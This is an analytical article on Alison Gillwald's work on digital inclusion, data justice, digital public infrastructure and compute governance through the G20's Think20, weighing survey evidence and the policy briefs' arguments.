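# Alison Gillwald's work on digital and AI policy in the G20 and Think20

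## Gillwald's roles in the Think20 and her starting point on digital inequality

Alison Gillwald is a South African researcher on digital and data policy. She founded Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town think tank that studies how Africans get and use digital services, and ran it until 2025. Before founding it, she set up the policy department of South Africa's first independent broadcasting regulator in 1995, according to the institute's profile of her, *Alison Gillwald*. President Mandela then appointed her to the founding council of the telecommunications regulator, which opened the country's mobile market. She later led the team that helped the African Union Commission with its Data Policy Framework.

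From 2023 to 2025, Gillwald took much of this work to the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. India, Brazil and South Africa held its one-year presidency in turn during that period. She worked mainly through the Think20 (T20), the official G20 engagement group through which think tanks send recommendations to governments.

### From a policy brief to an official text

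The T20's basic product is the policy brief, a short paper that ends in recommendations. Each year's organisers set up task forces on broad themes and call for abstracts. Authors, often from several countries, write the briefs. Each task force's leaders then gather common recommendations from the briefs into a statement, and the T20 condenses its recommendations into a communiqué, its final document. As Research ICT Africa's *Dr Alison Gillwald to Co-Chair T20 Task Force on Digital Transformation* explains, the communiqué goes to the G20's two official channels, the Sherpa Track, which the leaders' personal representatives run, and the Finance Track. Digital policy belongs to the Sherpa Track, where government officials in the Digital Economy Working Group negotiate the wording.

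Much is lost at each step. T20 India's digital task force had 21 members, and its statement, *Our Common Digital Future* (2022), condenses their meetings and working groups into a few pages. The communiqué does not bind any government, and negotiators need not read it.

A knowledge partner is an organisation that the presidency asks to draft papers and run workshops for a working group. It helps write the papers that officials negotiate over, which is a more direct role than that of a T20 author, who sends those officials advice. In 2025 the partners included the World Bank, the OECD, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN's telecoms agency) and Research ICT Africa. Research ICT Africa's *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda* describes how the partners presented recommendations at the working group's first two meetings, in April and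 June, and member states commented on them. Later meetings were for refining the outcome documents, and by then the institute's stated priority was to get particular language into them.

Even so, the partner has no vote, and agreement is rare. Marcelo Martinez, a Brazilian diplomat who worked on his country's presidency, said in July 2025 that Brazil had produced eleven documents in this working group, one of them a G20 product. Digital Watch's *Digital Cooperation for Inclusive Development* (2025) has the transcript.

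### Three presidencies

Gillwald played a small part in India's T20 in 2023. The task force's list of members does not include her, but it does include Stephanie Diepeveen of the British think tank ODI, who later became her co-chair. Gillwald contributed an essay, "Data for Development", one of fifteen that Pant and Malhotra (2023) collected in *Think20 India 2023* at the end of the cycle. In Research ICT Africa's *Global research collaboration to progress digital development* (2023), she wrote that the organisers had invited her paper and that her institute had been collaborating informally with partners in the Global South to carry one digital agenda through all three presidencies. In 2025 she spoke of extending work done with colleagues on India's and Brazil's T20 tracks. Her work on the Indian track seems to have consisted of the essay and her institute's informal collaboration.

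Research ICT Africa announced in February 2024 that Gillwald would coordinate T20 Brasil's sub-track on digital inclusion and meaningful connectivity (*Alison Gillwald appointed coordinator T20 Brasil*, 2024). T20 Brasil's *TF05 Inclusive digital transformation* lists two colleagues in the same role: Alexandre Barbosa of Cetic.br, the centre that produces Brazil's internet statistics, and Christian Kastrop of the Global Solutions Initiative in Germany. Gillwald also co-wrote three of the task force's briefs.

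In 2025 she co-chaired Task Force 2, on digital transformation, with Diepeveen and Teki Akuetteh of the Africa Digital Rights Hub in Ghana. She was also advising the South African government, and the programme for IGF's *Open Forum 71 South Africa G20 engagement on digital transformation* (2025), a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, lists both roles. Her institute was a knowledge partner. Jim Paterson, a South African official who worked on the presidency, told the July session that she had helped his side a good deal in finding its focus, and that digital inclusion had come first. By December, when Research ICT Africa's *Reflections from the Think20 Task Force on Digital Transformation* (2025) appeared, she had stepped down as director and become a Distinguished Fellow.

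The double role makes her influence hard to trace. If one of her ideas appears in both the T20 communiqué and an official G20 text, it may well have reached the G20 text through the knowledge partner, with little involvement from the T20.

### Why people stay offline

Gillwald's other arguments rest on the claim that many people stay offline even though networks now reach them. They do so because a phone or data costs too much, because they lack the income, schooling or skills, or because little online content is in their language. On this view, expanding networks does not by itself close the gap in internet use.

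She made the case in "A New Digital Deal Rather Than a Fourth Industrial Revolution Policy?", a 2021 chapter in a book on the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular label for AI, robotics and related technologies. Research ICT Africa's *Gillwald calls for ‘New Digital Deal’ in new MISTRA book on 4IR* reports her argument that the spread of advanced technology "is likely to increase inequality rather than alleviate or reduce it" unless governments design policy to correct unequal chances of using it. The idea predates the chapter, as the bibliography of her 2023 essay lists a 2017 item on a "connectivity paradox". The essay uses the term digital inequality paradox for the way inequality grows as more people connect.

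When phones carried only voice and text, the main divide was between people who had one and people who did not, because everyone with a phone got roughly the same service. Internet users benefit much less equally. Someone with a laptop, plenty of data and some training can work, study and sell online, while someone who buys a small data bundle now and then mostly scrolls. Connecting the second person improves the national statistics but doesn't close the gap between the two, and each new technology that depends on good access gives the first person another advantage.

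Evidence for this has to come from demand-side data, meaning surveys that show why people and firms, including those offline, do or do not use digital services. Research ICT Africa has run such surveys since 2004, and the series is now called After Access. *After Access 2022 survey* describes the last full round, which the Gates Foundation funded and which covered Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. Interviewers visited at least 1,000 households per country and questioned one randomly chosen person over fifteen in each household. A parallel survey covered at least 499 microenterprises per country, which are businesses with up to ten employees.

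The results are in AfriSIG's *After Access 2022-2023* (2024), a set of slides for an African school on internet governance. In 2022 only 38% of people were online. A lack of skills or of any awareness of the internet accounted for 48% of the reasons for staying offline. The leading reason was a lack of skills in Ethiopia, Nigeria and South Africa, and the lack of a suitable device in Ghana, Kenya and Uganda. Among people who were online, the cost of data was the main limit everywhere. About 97% of users went on social networks, and fewer than one in five did any work online.

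Many microenterprises had a smartphone but did not use the internet for business. In South Africa, 65% had a smartphone and 38% used the internet for business. The figures were 47% and 22% in Ghana, and 26% and 5% in Ethiopia.

Whether inequality rises as people connect is a separate question. The slides give the gender gap in internet access over three rounds for six of the seven countries. Some of the values exceed 100%, so the figures appear to measure how far men's rate of access exceeds women's.

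| Country | 2012 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 106% | 0% | 52% |
| Ghana | 91% | 41% | 27% |
| Kenya | 60% | 36% | 23% |
| Nigeria | 48% | 59% | 54% |
| South Africa | 36% | 16% | 2% |
| Uganda | 116% | 29% | 57% |

In Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, the gap shrank steadily as more people came online, which contradicts the paradox if it is a claim about access. Nigeria's gap hardly changed, and Uganda's fell and then doubled. Ethiopia's gap is recorded as zero for 2018, but so is its gap between town and country, which looks more like missing data than equality. Gillwald's claim holds up better if it is about who can benefit from being connected. The surveys show large differences in how people use the internet, but data from 2022 alone cannot show that this inequality is growing.

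Those figures are also getting old. Research ICT Africa's *After Access surveys* (2026) reported in June 2026 that interviewers had finished a new round in Kenya and were working in Rwanda, with first-time questions on occupation and AI use, and that the data would come out later in the year. The African polling network Afrobarometer has more recent figures from many more countries. Its *Africans increasingly online but digital safety remains low* (2026), which draws on surveys in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025, found that half of respondents used the internet at least a few times a week and another 10% less often. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different countries. But if 60% of Africans are now users of some kind, Gillwald's argument rests more on people with poor access and less on people with no access. Afrobarometer's work also casts doubt on Research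 ICT Africa's 2025 description of After Access as the only nationally representative demand-side surveys in Africa. The institute's 2026 wording, "one of the few", is more accurate.

### Statistics that count the unconnected

Andrew Partridge, then an economist at Research ICT Africa, and Graziela Castello of Cetic.br turned this into a proposal in a 2024 brief for T20 Brasil, in the task force where Gillwald was a coordinator. They start from the problem that cheap data from platforms and networks cover only people who are already online, and so miss most of the population in the countries with the most people offline. Official figures are often no better, because most African governments do not survey internet use, and the published rates are projections from the few countries that do.

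Research ICT Africa's *New policy briefs from T20 task force on Inclusive Digital Transformation* summarises the brief as five requirements for digital statistics. The brief lists four as numbered points and covers the remaining one, data protection, in its diagnosis.

- Analysts must be able to break the data down along several lines at once. A national gap between men and women may come mostly from poor rural women with little schooling, and a table by sex alone hides that.
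- The institutions that hold the data must protect personal information while keeping access to the results open.
- The sample must include people without access, because only they can explain what keeps them offline.
- The questions must go beyond access to meaningful connectivity: internet access good, cheap and safe enough, with the skills to use it, to be of real benefit.
- The survey must measure demand-side barriers, such as skills and income, among individuals, households and microenterprises.

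Donors have been moving their money from surveys like this to AI and open data. Partridge and Castello count 17 African countries in the 2008 round, 13 in 2012, 10 in 2018 and 8 in 2022. (The institute counts seven for 2022, but it also lists a partner in Senegal, which may explain the eighth.) Partridge and Castello propose a "data solidarity fund" under the G20, with donor grants, help in kind from national statistics offices, and perhaps 1% of the fees that people pay to register internet domain names. Brazil already pays for its surveys with domain fees. Most African countries would collect too little that way, as Gillwald pointed out at the July session, so they would need money from other countries. The T20's 2025 communiqué includes the call to fund digital statistics. Partridge and Castello expect the benefits to far exceed the costs, but they give no figure for either.

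### Ninety per cent connected, twenty per cent meaningfully

Such a survey can reveal how many people with a connection lack a meaningful one. At the July session, Martinez said that over 90% of Brazilians have a connection but only 20% have a meaningful one. He added that if Brazil is anywhere near the world average, the usual statement that a third of humanity is unconnected badly understates the problem.

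His numbers almost certainly come from a study that Castello led and NIC.br, Cetic.br's parent body, published in April 2024. The original figures differ slightly. Cetic.br's *Close to universalizing Internet access* (2024) reports that 84% of people aged ten and over used the internet and 22% had satisfactory connectivity. Martinez may have been thinking of a later count of users.

The researchers scored each person on nine indicators from Brazil's household survey, giving one point for each indicator met. The indicators cover the cost, type and speed of the home connection, the mobile plan, the number of devices per person, having a computer at home, using more than one kind of device, how often the person goes online, and how many kinds of places they go online from. The 22% of Brazilians who scored seven or more are in the top band, and a third scored two or less.

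The top band included 83% of people in the richest social class but only 1% of those in the poorest. It included 28% of men and 17% of women, although the number of users barely differs between the sexes. Only 24% of people aged 16 to 24 reached the top band, which suggests that the problem may not disappear as younger generations replace older ones. The results had improved since 2017, when 10% of people were in the top band and 48% were in the bottom one.

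The 22% figure depends on the choice of seven as the cut-off. At five, the share would be about 42%. Barbosa, who manages Cetic.br, called the scale an exercise that will need revision. A bigger problem for the demand-side argument is that none of the nine indicators measures skills, which the researchers analysed separately, and two, the type and speed of the home connection, describe the network. The study is good evidence that "internet user" is too crude a category, but weaker evidence that infrastructure is no longer the obstacle. It is also not independent of the T20 work, since Castello co-wrote the T20 brief and Barbosa coordinated the sub-track with Gillwald.

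### The case for building more network

People cannot adopt a service that does not reach them. Afrobarometer's *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025) lists reliable electricity and internet access, along with devices and skills, among the things that people on the wrong side of the divide often lack. The Ghana volume of Research ICT Africa's *Digital Africa post the pandemic* describes extending high-speed connectivity as a significant challenge, and the organisation's volume on Tanzania attributes much of that country's progress to competition between operators and public investment in broadband. In her prologue to NIC.br's *Meaningful Connectivity* (2024), Renata Mielli, who coordinates Brazil's national Internet Steering Committee, calls for investment in trunk lines, in the links from those lines to local networks, and in mobile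 coverage.

Partridge and Castello's definition of demand is also a problem. They write that demand-side issues are "overwhelmingly" the main barrier, but they include the price of access, which depends partly on supply. A second operator or a cheaper trunk line can lower it. The survey question also fails to capture some supply problems, because a villager who has never heard of the internet will give that as the reason for being offline and will not mention that the nearest mast is forty kilometres away.

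Coverage and even low prices have often failed to bring people online. Research ICT Africa's *Digital Africa post the pandemic* found that Nigeria has impressive coverage figures, but more than two-thirds of its adults own no smartphone. Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda were all among the ten cheapest African countries for a gigabyte of mobile data in the third quarter of 2024, yet in 2022 more than half of their adults were offline. A low price in dollars can still be high for a poor household. Some barriers have nothing to do with networks. ITU's *Beyond the Access Gap*, which presents over 1,000 interviews from four African countries, describes husbands who control their wives' phones. The mobile industry now partly agrees. GSMA Intelligence's *Accelerating Smartphone Adoption in Africa* (2026) attributes slow progress to persistent barriers facing the most vulnerable groups. However, operators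 would have to pay for many of the missing masts, so they have a financial reason to attribute the problem to handsets.

Partridge and Castello concede that infrastructure is critical. T20 South Africa's *Digital Transformation* lists several briefs on it published by the task force that Gillwald co-chaired, including two on networks that communities build or help to run. The disagreement is over where to spend the next dollar, and the answer depends on the place. The demand-side argument is strong in Lagos or São Paulo, where there is a signal nearly everywhere, but much less certain in rural Ethiopia. Urban Ethiopians were more than two and a half times as likely as rural ones to be online in 2022, but a lack of masts, a lack of electricity and poverty would all produce that gap. Matching each respondent's location to a coverage map would show how many people have a signal and still stay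 offline.

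## Sharing the benefits of data and digital public infrastructure

Gillwald's argument about data starts from the fact that people who stay offline are also missing from the data that companies and governments collect online. *Equitable Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Gillwald, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024), a T20 Brasil brief, argues that privacy law protects people from some uses of data but does not address who benefits from the others. Gillwald wrote it with Carla Rodrigues and Mariana Rielli of Data Privacy Brasil, Jai Vipra of the Indian group IT for Change and Jamie Fuller of Research ICT Africa.

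They call their position data justice, the view that data rules should correct unfair distributions of harm and benefit as well as protect privacy. The Brazilian task force gave it a "pivotal role" in its statement, T20 Brasil's *Inclusive digital transformation*. The African Union's version means equal representation of people, languages and cultures in the digital space, according to Digital Watch's *WS #257 Data for Impact Equitable Sustainable DPI Data Governance* (2025), a report on a session at the Internet Governance Forum. This is a weaker demand, because a database could represent every African accurately while all the profits from it went elsewhere.

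### From privacy to a share of the gains

The argument relies on a common division of human rights into three generations. First-generation rights are civil and political, such as privacy, free speech, assembly and the vote, and a state respects them largely by leaving people alone. Second-generation rights are economic and social, such as education, health care and an adequate standard of living, and a state has to provide something to fulfil them. Third-generation rights belong to whole groups or to everyone, and the usual example is the right to a healthy environment. Gillwald and her co-authors call these "planetary rights" and say almost nothing more about them, so their case depends on the first two generations.

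It goes roughly like this. AI systems learn from data, and most of the data come from people who bank, work and shop online. Everyone else is missing or badly described, and AI systems then help to make decisions about them anyway. Meanwhile a few companies hold most of the data. Gillwald and colleagues report that China and the United States account for over 90% of the market value of the 70 largest platforms, Europe for 4%, and Africa and Latin America together for 1%. (They take the figures from a 2022 brief that Gillwald also co-wrote.)

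Existing rules hardly address any of this, because they mostly forbid certain uses of personal data and punish violations. Data protection law does not cover air-quality readings, because they identify nobody, even though a city may use them to decide which neighbourhoods to clean up. A later brief from T20 South Africa (2025) similarly argues that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has fallen short on "systemic power asymmetries". Even if privacy were perfectly enforced, people who are excluded now would remain so. They would not even have their first-generation rights in full, since free speech online is worth little to someone who can't read or can't afford data.

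Gillwald and her co-authors want governments to widen access as well as prevent harm. They propose antitrust action, compulsory data sharing, and positive discrimination for marginalised groups in data access and public procurement. Regulators would have to coordinate across borders, because large companies can otherwise play countries off against each other.

Gillwald and colleagues' account of the problem is stronger than one of their remedies. They describe better representation of marginalised groups as "the primary way to deal with bias" in large datasets. But if a bank has refused loans to people in a township for decades, adding more of its records will train a lending system to refuse them more confidently. The co-authors acknowledge that the data contain historical injustice, so somebody has to correct for it as well as fill in the gaps. They also say that the gap in human development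 matters more than gaps in data systems, which means better schools and higher incomes may help marginalised people more than any data rule.

### Why sharing needs a price

The brief's economic premise is that data are a public good because they are "inherently non-rivalrous and non-excludable", a claim Research ICT Africa repeats in its summary. Only the first property holds. Data are non-rivalrous because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, so a thousand researchers can use the same rainfall records. A good is non-excludable if nobody can keep others from using it, as with street lighting, but companies routinely restrict access to datasets with passwords, contracts and paid interfaces. The brief itself criticises the "enclosure of data assets", which could not happen if data were non-excludable.

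This mistake doesn't refute the conclusion. If data were non-excludable, nobody would need a law to make companies share them. The better argument is that holders can exclude people, and that doing so is wasteful because an extra user costs almost nothing. But holders have often paid to collect the data in the hope of profiting from them, and a sharing rule can prevent that profit.

In an invented example, a firm spends 50 collecting a dataset and earns 60 from exclusive use. If it has to share the data, competition cuts its earnings to 30, but other users gain 80.

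| Rule | Firm | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | 60 − 50 = 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Compulsory sharing without payment | Would lose 20, so collects nothing: 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing for a payment of 40 | 30 + 40 − 50 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 | 60 |

Unpaid sharing leaves everybody with nothing. Any payment between 30 and 80 makes both the firm and the other users better off than under exclusive use.

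The result depends heavily on the collection cost of 50. A ride-hailing company has to record its trips to run its service. If collection cost it only 5, it would still make 25 under unpaid sharing and would carry on as before. Compulsory free sharing therefore suits data that companies gather as a by-product, but works badly for data that someone has to produce deliberately, such as medical scans that doctors have labelled by hand. Gillwald and colleagues recommend "mandatory data sharing policies" without drawing this distinction or mentioning payment. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, obliges companies to share data from connected devices with other firms at the user's request, but lets them charge those firms reasonable compensation. The Act also covers non-personal data, so the brief's description of such data as "close to completely unregulated"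 is too strong for Europe.

Charging for data creates a problem in poorer countries, where the start-ups and universities that most need the data are the least able to pay 40. A public fund or a capped fee could help. A harder problem is that the "others" who benefit may well be the same few companies, because shared data are worth most to whoever has the engineers and computers to use them. The task force that Gillwald co-chaired in 2025 seems to have noticed this, as its statement in the T20 South Africa (2025) communiqué calls for "equitable rather than merely 'open' systems".

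### Privacy and stewardship

The arithmetic above also leaves out the people the data describe. Sharing a hospital's records might bring other users a gain of 80 and still expose its patients. Removing names is not a reliable fix, because someone can often identify a person by combining several datasets. Gillwald and her co-authors accept this, and add that Indigenous communities may want to restrict access to their knowledge so that companies and scientists can't exploit it. Rielli herself said at the June 2025 session reported by Digital Watch that economic value from data, however widely shared, is not public value if it undermines people's rights.

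The brief proposes "responsible stewardship mechanisms" but does not describe them. T20 South Africa names one, the data trust. Usually, people or organisations hand control of their data to trustees, who have a legal duty to act in their interest and who decide who may use the data and for what. For example, a trust set up by a group of clinics could let a university study malaria records on the trust's own computers but refuse an insurer access.

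A trust meets much of the privacy objection because it can share data without publishing them. It works only because data are excludable, since trustees who couldn't refuse access would have nothing to bargain with. Someone still has to pay and supervise the trustees, and they can't take back what an AI model has already learned. A trust also can't resolve a tension within the brief, which recommends both compulsory sharing and data minimisation rules that would leave companies with less data to share.

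### Who gains when data cross borders

All of this is harder when the company and the people in its data are in different countries. The main proposal is data free flow with trust, the principle that data should cross borders freely where privacy, security and legal safeguards are in place. Japan brought it to the G20 in 2019. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute, a Canadian non-profit, argued for it on 27 June 2025 at a session she and Gillwald convened. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #71 Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion* (2025), she said demands to keep data on local servers were growing, often at the expense of an open internet, and that no strong global agreement existed. She wanted Canada, which then held the G7 presidency, to bring governments and others together to write shared principles.

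Musoni, Karkare and Teevan argue in *Cross-border data flows in Africa* that the continent also needs more cross-border data sharing, both for its free trade area and for AI development, and that national agendas get in the way. Bulelani Jili warns that rules that keep data within a country could affect several of the free trade area's provisions on services. Such rules would probably burden small firms most, since a start-up in Kigali can't afford to rent separate servers in every country where it has customers.

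Businesses point to the cost of compliance. Digital Watch reported that Andrew Vennekotter of Amazon Web Services said at the earlier June session that this cost can reach 40% of a product's value in some jurisdictions. His figure is about prescriptive rules in general, and his employer sells cloud services across borders.

Gillwald replied to Diya that the free flow of data under present conditions does not deserve the word "trust", because the two sides don't start as equals. She said that 70% of traffic leaves Africa and only 30% comes in. She wanted mechanisms to correct the uneven harms and opportunities, but did not ask for data to be kept local. She mentioned T20 briefs on regulating access to data and computing power, and pointed to Africa's data policy frameworks, which stress redistribution and justice. These frameworks are weak as independent support for her position, because she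 led the team that helped the African Union with its framework.

She named no source for the 70% and 30%. *Anchoring the African Internet Ecosystem* (Kende, 2020), published by the non-profit Internet Society, has similar numbers. About 30% of traffic in Kenya and Nigeria was local in 2012, so around 70% was not, and by 2020 the local share was nearly 70%. If her figure comes from numbers like these, it describes where people's content is stored, not which way the data move. Taken literally, her figure is doubtful. Intelligent CIO Africa reports that global social media, streaming and cloud platforms drive most of Africa's traffic. A person watching a video receives far more data than they send, so more data should be coming in than going out.

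Africa depends heavily on servers abroad. Phokeer (2024), in *Towards Measuring Traffic Locality*, describes how the Internet Society located the servers of each country's 1,000 most popular websites by testing the sites through home internet connections, then weighted the results by each network's market share. Only three African countries got more than half of those sites from local servers, and the figure for the Democratic Republic of Congo was 2%. ITPulse's *Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya exchange 80% internet traffic locally, says report* (2021) suggests that some larger markets do much better on other measures.

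None of these figures measures value. A two-hour film takes up several gigabytes and reveals little about the viewer, while a borrower's repayment history fits into a few kilobytes and may decide whether they get a loan. The local share of internet traffic in Kenya and Nigeria more than doubled in eight years, partly because all the large international content providers put storage equipment in both countries. Kende estimates that exchanging traffic locally saves $6 million a year in Kenya and $40 million in Nigeria. But the same foreign companies still owned the platforms, and presumably most of the profit still went to them.

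Gillwald's conclusion would be easier to defend without the traffic figure. The platform valuations in the 2024 brief are closer to the evidence she needs, although share prices reflect much more than data. An estimate of how much companies earn from African users' data, and how much of that comes back as wages, taxes or licence fees, would settle the question.

Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders* (2024) summarises an African session in December 2024 at which panellists took a middle position. They would sort data by type, keep some in their home country and let the rest cross borders. It seems sensible to keep security files at home and let shipping records leave, for example, but this approach doesn't settle who profits from the data that leave.

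### The dispute in 2026

No global agreement has settled the matter. Gillwald said in June 2025 that there was no consensus within the G20 either, though data had become prominent enough for the think tanks and civil society groups to ask for a separate "D20".

The most direct attempt is at the UN, where the Global Digital Compact of 2024 called for a working group on data governance. The group has 27 state and 27 non-state members, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. IISD's *Working group on data governance at all levels established* sets out the group's mandate, which covers both sides of the argument between Diya and Gillwald: how to share the benefits of data, and how to let data cross borders safely. The group also deals with basic principles and with making data systems work together.

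Progress has been slow. The members needed their first two meetings, in May and July 2025, to agree on terms of reference. They also adopted a useful rule, which Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025) calls "modified consensus". Where members disagree, the report can set out their differences in the main text, so no single member can block it. Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, who sits on the group and co-led Gillwald's 2025 task force, has pressed it to treat its four topics together, as IT for Change's *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* explains. This matters for Gillwald's argument because if governments agree on free data flows first and leave benefits for later, poorer countries will have given away their main source of bargaining power.

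The group's report is for the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026. UNCTAD scheduled a seventh meeting for 8 and 9 September to continue preparing it. Meanwhile, regional deals are progressing. CNA's *Singapore-China ties* (2026) reported in November on a draft guide to help firms with contracts and data protection laws when they transfer data between Southeast Asia and China. The guide addresses companies' legal difficulties, which are much easier to agree on than how to divide the gains.

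### Conditions on digital public infrastructure

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) consists of shared digital systems, such as identity, payments and data exchange, that public and private services use. Governments have more say over these systems than over foreign platforms, so they could apply data justice most directly here.

Supporters of DPI compare it to roads and railways. In *Scaling Digital Public Infrastructure for Transformative Development*, another brief for South Africa's T20, Bayuo, Miliza and Floyd (2025) argue that common systems let governments reach more people and let public and private services share the same infrastructure. A small bank, for example, can reach customers without building its own payment network. But coverage again does not guarantee use. They report that mobile broadband reaches 95% of the world's population but only 57% use mobile internet, and that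 only 31% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa say they can use a mobile phone for financial transactions.

Gillwald's 2025 task force concluded that DPI can "exacerbate economic and social inequalities" where networks are uneven, people lack digital skills and nobody has adapted the design to local needs. A new digital service can leave people worse off because it often replaces an old one. If a pension office moves to an app and closes its counter, a pensioner without a smartphone loses the service she had.

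T20 South Africa's task force therefore asks for broadband and working data systems to support the new services, and for versions that people can use offline, in their own language or with someone's help. It also wants institutions strong enough to stop companies from shutting out competitors or extracting data. T20 South Africa's *The G20 should challenge the power dynamics in digital public infrastructure* also calls for limits on the state, because a government with weak democratic safeguards can use the same systems for mass surveillance. The task force acknowledges that research on how DPI works in practice is scarce, so these conditions are based mostly on reasoned predictions.

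### India and Brazil as test cases

India has three of the best-known systems: Aadhaar, a biometric identity scheme; UPI, which moves money instantly between bank accounts; and DEPA, a framework that lets people consent to having their records passed between institutions. Bayuo and colleagues credit them with scale, which is impressive but doesn't show who is left out.

An audience member at the June 2025 session gave an example from India's digital health system. They said doctors could share patient records more efficiently, but people with leprosy or disabilities struggled to enrol in Aadhaar, and people with HIV stayed out of the digital records because of stigma. This is one person's account, reported by Digital Watch without any numbers. It is plausible, though, because Aadhaar relies on fingerprints and iris scans, and leprosy can damage both hands and eyes. Broadband and training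 would not help either group much. People with leprosy or disabilities need another way to enrol, and people with HIV need good reason to believe their records will stay confidential.

Brazil's best-known system is Pix, an instant payment service that the central bank launched in 2020 and requires large banks to offer. Most Brazilian adults now use it, although only 22% of Brazilians had satisfactory connectivity in the Cetic.br study. A payment needs very little data, so a poor connection is often enough. This is a reason not to make good internet access a precondition for every kind of DPI. But people who can't use Pix can still pay in cash, while a patient whose clinic requires a digital identity may have no alternative, so providing an offline option may matter more than improving broadband.

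UPI is the fairer comparison with Pix, and it too is widely used. But Brazilians mostly use Pix through their own bank's app, while two private apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle most UPI payments. Payal Malik, an economist formerly at India's competition authority, warned about this kind of concentration at the June session. She said that users gravitate to the biggest service on a public system, and its owner can then build a private monopoly on the data. *Towards an Integrated Data Governance Framework for DPI* (Chetty, Linder et al., 2025), a brief that Malik co-wrote, calls for the terms of public-private partnerships to guard against this. At the session, Malik called more specifically for contracts that oblige the private partner to act in the public interest.

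Accountable institutions can also stop a bad system. Bayuo and colleagues cite Kenya's Huduma Namba identity scheme as an example of DPI in everyday life, but Kenya's High Court ruled its rollout unlawful in 2021 because the government had not first assessed the risks to personal data. According to Digital Watch's report of the June session, about 60% of African countries have data privacy laws, but only 7% have digital payment systems that work with one another, and nine countries can exchange data in real time. Most governments have yet to build these systems, so they could still write the task force's conditions into the contracts.

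## Computing power and platform work in an inclusive AI economy

A government that wants to run its own digital infrastructure or AI also needs compute, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud services used to train and run AI systems. Most governments have very little. In the T20 Brasil brief *Governing Computational Infrastructure for Strong and Just AI Economies* (2024), Jai Vipra, Gillwald and six others extend the data justice argument to compute. They ask the G20 to agree on how countries share it and who may control it.

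### From chips to decisions

Only a handful of firms can design and make the chips that large AI models need, which is one reason these models cost so much. Vipra and colleagues put the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at about $630 million. They also report that the largest model trained in a university used less than 1% of the compute of the largest one trained in industry.

A start-up that can't afford its own chips has to rent them from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Alibaba. These companies increasingly design chips, build AI models and own the platforms that sell them, so they can give their own products priority access to scarce hardware. Start-ups that succeed anyway tend to end up owned or heavily funded by one of these companies. Concentration in chips and cloud services thus leads to concentration in AI, mostly in the United States and to some extent in China.

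The last step of the argument goes from markets to politics. Vipra and colleagues describe the result as "unilateral decision-making in AI with universal ramifications". A few people choose what kind of AI to build, and their choices eliminate jobs and cause pollution in countries that had no say. This step is weaker than the others, because a government without any chips can still ban a lending system or fine the company that sells it. A small country has less leverage than a large one, though, since the company would lose less by leaving.

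Newer figures support the claim that access to compute is very unequal. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* reports that about 75% of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States. The US and China together account for around 65% of global AI investment, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). Fabro Steibel, speaking at a conference session covered in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, said that Brazil has 1% of the world's data centres but only 0.2% of its computing power. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but, by most estimates, 1% or less of its data-centre capacity. If African data centres are like Brazilian ones, Africa's share of AI hardware is smaller still.

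### Sharing compute and limiting its costs

The brief proposes that the G20 commit to investing in open and shared compute, ruling out remote hardware controls unless countries agree on them, and assessing and limiting the environmental damage.

"Open" here refers largely to software. If a developer's programs run only on one company's chips, the developer has to rewrite them to switch to a cheaper chip, so the company can charge more. Vipra and colleagues want governments to use competition policy to separate software from hardware, and to fund open-source alternatives and common protocols for cloud services. They also want neighbouring countries to share facilities, because a poor country that buys its own takes the money from clinics and schools and may get little back.

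Suppose ten countries can afford 100 chips each. A training job that takes ten months on one country's chips could take about one month on a pool of 1,000. But if all ten countries want the whole pool in the same month, nine have to wait. Speakers at a Duke University discussion thought shared compute may be technically feasible, and the difficult part is deciding who sets priorities when demand exceeds supply. The brief does not address who would decide.

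A shared facility also needs reliable power, water and engineers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expect such projects to take years to noticeably reduce global inequality. In the meantime, they suggest, part of the world's existing capacity could be reserved for the Global South at a subsidised price. This would help sooner, but the machines would stay under foreign control. Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, treat compute as one of three things to finance in poorer countries. The other two are data and algorithms, and a country that lacks both would gain little from chips alone.

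On the environment, the brief calls for a global study of AI's whole supply chain, payments to communities affected by data centres, and limits on the energy and water that very large ones may use. It wrongly says that a single advanced AI chip can use more energy than the average US household. Its source gives the power of Nvidia's H100 chip as 700 watts, which is about 6,100 kilowatt-hours in a year of non-stop use, while an average American home uses over 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Counting the rest of the server and its cooling might close the gap. The proposals don't depend on this comparison. They are, however, in tension with the wish for more compute in poor countries, which would then have to meet the data centres' demand for water and power.

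### Chips that a foreign government could switch off

The most contested commitment concerns remote control of hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe a possible design in which a small processor on the chip holds a digital licence that a regulator signs and periodically renews over the network. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. The chip could also log its workloads so that the regulator can later check what its owner used it for.

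Vipra and colleagues give three reasons against this. One government could spy on another country's AI systems or disable them, which no country would accept. Countries that fear this would each try to build a separate supply of chips, at great expense and mostly without success. And governments would gain sweeping power over what individuals do with their own computers.

The worry about individuals is the weakest of these, at least for now. Sastry and colleagues propose excluding consumer hardware, and they estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres were only about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. But they warn that consumer and data-centre hardware may become harder to separate.

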